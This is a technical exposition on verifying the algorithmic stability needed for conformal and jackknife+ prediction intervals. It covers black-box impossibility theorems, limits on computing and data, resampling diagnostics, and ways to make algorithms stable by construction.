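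For neural networks, neither method has a usable constant. Lee and Zhang used the convex formula for a network with 20 hidden units, although it has no guarantee there. Coverage stayed close to the target on data about Boston house prices and diabetes progression. Ndiaye found that a constant of order 1/n gave a good approximation for a small network, although it was not a proven bound. Ndiaye warns that when the constants are unknown, the method may be unsafe or give uninformative intervals, and split conformal remains more flexible.

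## Can stability be verified from data?

If an algorithm is too complex to analyse in theory, we could run it on many data sets and measure how much its predictions change. Kim and Barber (2022) proved in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* that, without further assumptions, such tests can rarely certify stability at the sample size we train on.

### A test for black-box algorithms

In this section, an algorithm is stable if removing one of n training examples changes the prediction at a new point by more than ε with probability at most ν. ν* denotes the true probability of such a change.

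Kim and Barber consider tests that receive N examples from an unknown distribution. A test can run the algorithm any number of times, on real, resampled or invented data, but it can't inspect the code. It then either certifies the algorithm as stable or doesn't. For every algorithm and distribution with ν* above ν, the probability that the test certifies the algorithm must not exceed the test level, say 5%. The power of the test is the probability that it certifies a stable algorithm.

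The simplest valid test splits the data into independent batches of n examples. For each batch, it trains the algorithm on all n examples and again on n − 1 of them, then compares the two predictions at a new point. The number of batches in which the predictions differ by more than ε follows a binomial distribution, and the test certifies the algorithm as stable if this number is low enough.

Suppose ν = 0.1 and the algorithm is perfectly stable, meaning its predictions never move by more than ε. A test with one batch will then find no large move. But an algorithm with ν* just above 0.1 also shows no large move about 90% of the time. To keep false certificates down to 5%, the test can certify only 1 in 18 of the cases without a large move, chosen at random. Its power is therefore 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06. With k batches, the probability that the unstable algorithm shows no large move in any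 of them is about 0.9ᵏ, and the power rises to 0.05/0.9ᵏ.

| Batches | Examples needed for n = 500 | Power if predictions never move | Power if they move 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 6% | 5% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 14% | 9% |
| 20 | 10,000 | 41% | 15% |
| 28 | 14,000 | 96% | 23% |

The test needs 28 batches, or 28 times as much data as we use for training, to reach power near 95%. If predictions move 5% of the time, still well within the 10% limit, the test needs about 300 batches.

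A certificate for ν = 0.1 would also be too weak for the coverage theorems. In the probability version of Liang and Barber's theorem for jackknife+, where ν refers to adding m examples, the stability term is 2∛(2ν), which exceeds 1 for ν = 0.1. Keeping the term to 0.05 requires a ν of about 0.000008, which would take about 380,000 batches to certify even for a perfectly stable algorithm.

### Why a more sophisticated test doesn't help

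The batch test seems wasteful, since it fits the algorithm only twice per batch. However, Kim and Barber proved that for real-valued data, every valid test satisfies

power ≤ level × ( (1 − ν*)/(1 − ν) )^(N/n).

For a perfectly stable algorithm and a whole number of batches, the batch test reaches this limit. In the example with N = n, the power cannot exceed 0.06, however many times the algorithm is refitted.

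The proof hides an instability where the test won't find it:

1. Even a test that runs forever uses only a countable number of response values, and there are uncountably many real numbers. Some value y* therefore has zero probability of ever appearing in the test.
2. Change the algorithm so that y* acts as a trigger. If a training set of size n contains y*, the new algorithm's prediction is more than ε above every prediction that the original makes after leaving out one example. Otherwise the two algorithms agree.
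3. Change the distribution so that each response is replaced by y* with a small probability c. A training set then contains the trigger with probability 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ, and removing any one example causes a large move. We choose c just large enough to make the new algorithm unstable, which requires (1 − c)ⁿ to be just below (1 − ν)/(1 − ν*).
4. A valid test certifies this unstable algorithm with probability at most 5%. But with probability (1 − c)ᴺ, none of the N examples contains the trigger, and the test gives the same result as for the original algorithm and distribution. The power for the original is therefore at most 0.05/(1 − c)ᴺ, which gives the theorem.

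For n = 500, ν = 0.1 and a perfectly stable original, the trigger needs to affect only about one example in 4,700, so it is absent from 90% of data sets of that size.

Knowing that the algorithm always returns a simple predictor, such as a linear function, doesn't help. Kim and Barber proved almost the same limit for tests that have access to the fitted function and need to be valid only for algorithms that return linear functions. The trigger is in the fitting procedure, so the fitted function can change abruptly even if it is always linear. Estimating ν* is no easier than testing it, because any upper confidence limit for ν* can serve as a test.

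### Finite data and limited computing

If the responses are only yes or no, every possible value appears in the data and the proof no longer works. Luo and Barber extended the result to such cases and also took into account that computing power is limited. Let B be the total number of training examples in all the fits that a test performs, so that 1,000 fits to 500 examples use a budget of 500,000. Let r = (1 − ν*)/(1 − ν). The power is then at most the smallest of three limits:

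| What is scarce | Limit on power |
|---|---|
| Computing | level × r^(B/n) |
| Labelled examples | level × r^(N/n) / (1 − B/number of possible responses) |
| Feature vectors | level × r̃^(N′/n) / (1 − B/number of possible feature vectors) |

Here N′ also counts examples without a response, and r̃ is r with ν + 1/n in place of ν. The second and third limits apply only if B is smaller than the number of possible values.

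The denominators come from a counting argument. By the earlier proof, for each possible response y, the probability that the test certifies the algorithm without ever using y is at most level × r^(N/n). If we add these probabilities over all possible responses, we count each certificate at least (number of responses − B) times, because a test with budget B uses at most B responses. Dividing the bound on the sum by this number gives the second limit.

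For example, suppose there are 500 examples with 30 yes/no features and a yes/no response, and the test performs 100,000 fits to 500 examples each. The budget is then 50 million, but there are about 1.07 billion possible feature vectors. With ν = 0.1, the power for a perfectly stable algorithm is below 0.06. With 20 features there are only about a million vectors, and the third limit no longer applies. Luo and Barber conclude that with limited data, certification is possible only when the data space is small enough for an essentially exhaustive search. Rounding real numbers to 64 bits doesn't make the space small enough, because each number can still take about 10¹⁹ values.

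The computing limit holds even with unlimited data. A randomised algorithm could be unstable for just over 10% of its random seeds, and a test can detect this only by trying enough seeds. In the example with ν = 0.1, reaching 95% power requires at least 28 fits. Luo and Barber proved a similar limit for deterministic algorithms under a mild condition on the distribution.

### Resampling as a diagnostic

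Refitting an algorithm to resampled data can still reveal instability. If predictions jump in many refits, the algorithm is probably unstable. The absence of jumps is much weaker evidence of stability.

Jackknife+ already fits 500 leave-one-out predictors, so one more fit to all 500 examples lets us measure how far the prediction at a new point moves when each example is removed. This would detect the clock algorithms, even though their leave-one-out errors look normal. But the 500 moves all come from one training set, so they don't count as 500 batches. With the trigger in Kim and Barber's proof, every removal causes a large move if the training set contains y*, and none does otherwise, so all 500 moves together carry only as much information as one.

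Kim and Barber also describe a bootstrap version, which draws training sets from the available examples with replacement. A bootstrap sample of 500 contains only about 316 distinct examples, and this can distort the result in either direction:

- For the single-nearest-neighbour rule, removing an example often has no effect because the sample contains another copy of it. The nearest neighbour of a new point changes with probability of about 0.58/n, when the true figure is 1/n.
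- For least squares with 316 features, a bootstrap sample has about as many distinct examples as features, which is where least squares is most erratic. The real fit, with 500 distinct examples, is much more stable.

Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend repeating all the steps of model building on, say, 1,000 bootstrap samples and plotting each patient's new risk estimates against the original one. In a simulation, they fitted lasso logistic regression to 1,000 separate samples of 100 people. For one person with a true risk of about 50%, the estimates ranged from 14% to 85%. This variation is useful to know about before basing a treatment on the estimate, but it comes from replacing the whole sample, whereas the coverage theorems need predictions to be stable when only some examples change.

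Cory-Wright and Gómez (2025), in *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation*, use a stability estimate to choose between models. To estimate instability, they leave out each cross-validation fold in turn, average the absolute change in the loss over all the training examples, and take the largest of these averages. They then select the model with the smallest weighted sum of cross-validation error and estimated instability, using a second round of cross-validation to set the weight. On 13 real data sets, this reduced the average squared error on test data by 5.6% for sparse regression and 6.8% for decision trees, compared with ordinary cross-validation. In a simplified ridge regression problem, they proved that the procedure helps when the signal is weak relative to the noise and hurts when it is strong.

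They also proved a bound on the test error that contains the estimated instability. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because one of the bound's correction terms must cover every change in the loss that the algorithm could produce on any training set, and we can't calculate that term for a black box. With 500 examples, five folds, 100 candidate models and a failure probability of 5%, another correction term alone is 0.22 times the range of the loss. But both terms are the same for every candidate, so they matter less for choosing a model than for guaranteeing its error.

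Checking the stability of the wrong quantity can also be misleading. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2025) studies confidence intervals for the difference in error between two algorithms. These intervals require the difference in the algorithms' losses to be stable relative to how much it varies between examples. The paper proves that two lasso fits with slightly different penalties can each be stable in this relative sense while the difference in their losses is not. Someone who checked each fit separately could therefore wrongly trust the interval for the difference.

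### Guarantees that need no black-box test

The impossibility results don't apply if we can analyse the algorithm. With 20 nearest neighbours and 500 training examples, removing a random example changes the prediction at a new point with probability at most 20/500, or 0.04. This bound certifies ν = 0.1 for every distribution without using any data.

For some algorithms, a computer can do the analysis. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) follows the training procedure step by step and bounds the parameters that could result if some training examples were removed. Suppose a batch of four examples has gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 6 for one parameter. Removing one example gives an average gradient between 2 (if we drop the 6) and 3.67 (if we drop the 1). The bounds are valid but wider than necessary, because the method treats each parameter separately and may drop different examples for different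 parameters. They also apply to one particular training set, whereas ν* is an average over training sets.

Luo and Barber suggest studying partially black-box algorithms, such as a complex procedure that constructs features for a simple regression. If that procedure was trained on separate data, the stability bounds for the regression apply directly. If both parts use the same data, changing one example can change all the features.

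Assuming a particular data distribution also helps, because we can then simulate as many training sets as we need. With 10,000 simulated sets, the standard error for a ν* of 1% is 0.1 percentage points, but the estimate is only as reliable as the assumed distribution.

We can also require stability only on the actual training set. Kim and Barber point out that the proof of average coverage for the jackknife depends on how much the leave-one-out predictions change when a new example is added to that set. They leave open how well we can test this weaker property. A rare trigger is no longer a problem, because it would have to affect 10% of new examples to violate ν = 0.1. If we have 28 spare examples, we can add each one separately to the same training set and count how many cause large changes. Given the training set, these changes are independent, so the calculation for the batch test applies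 with the 28 examples in place of 28 batches. The resulting certificate is valid only for that training set.

We can also make an algorithm stable by construction, for instance by bagging it. Barber and Samworth generalise this to other ways of averaging and other changes to the data. For any algorithm with predictions between 0 and 1, their bound depends only on the type of change and the averaging scheme. Suppose we add normal noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every response, refit, and average the predictions over many repetitions. If one response changes by 1, their theorem implies that the average prediction changes by at most 0.04. A trigger like y* has no effect, since the noise almost never produces that exact value. However, every fit uses much noisier data. *Stabilizing black-box algorithms through task-oriented randomization* (2026) also adds randomness and gives a guarantee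 that depends on the algorithm only through the range of its output.

Split conformal prediction gives prediction intervals without requiring stability, so we don't need to verify it if we use that method. Certifying stability for training sets of 500 examples takes about 14,000 examples in the best case with ν = 0.1. If we instead use half of those 14,000 for fitting and half for calibration, Vovk's bound limits the excess miscoverage to 1.5 percentage points for at least 95% of training sets. The predictor is also fitted to 7,000 examples instead of 500.
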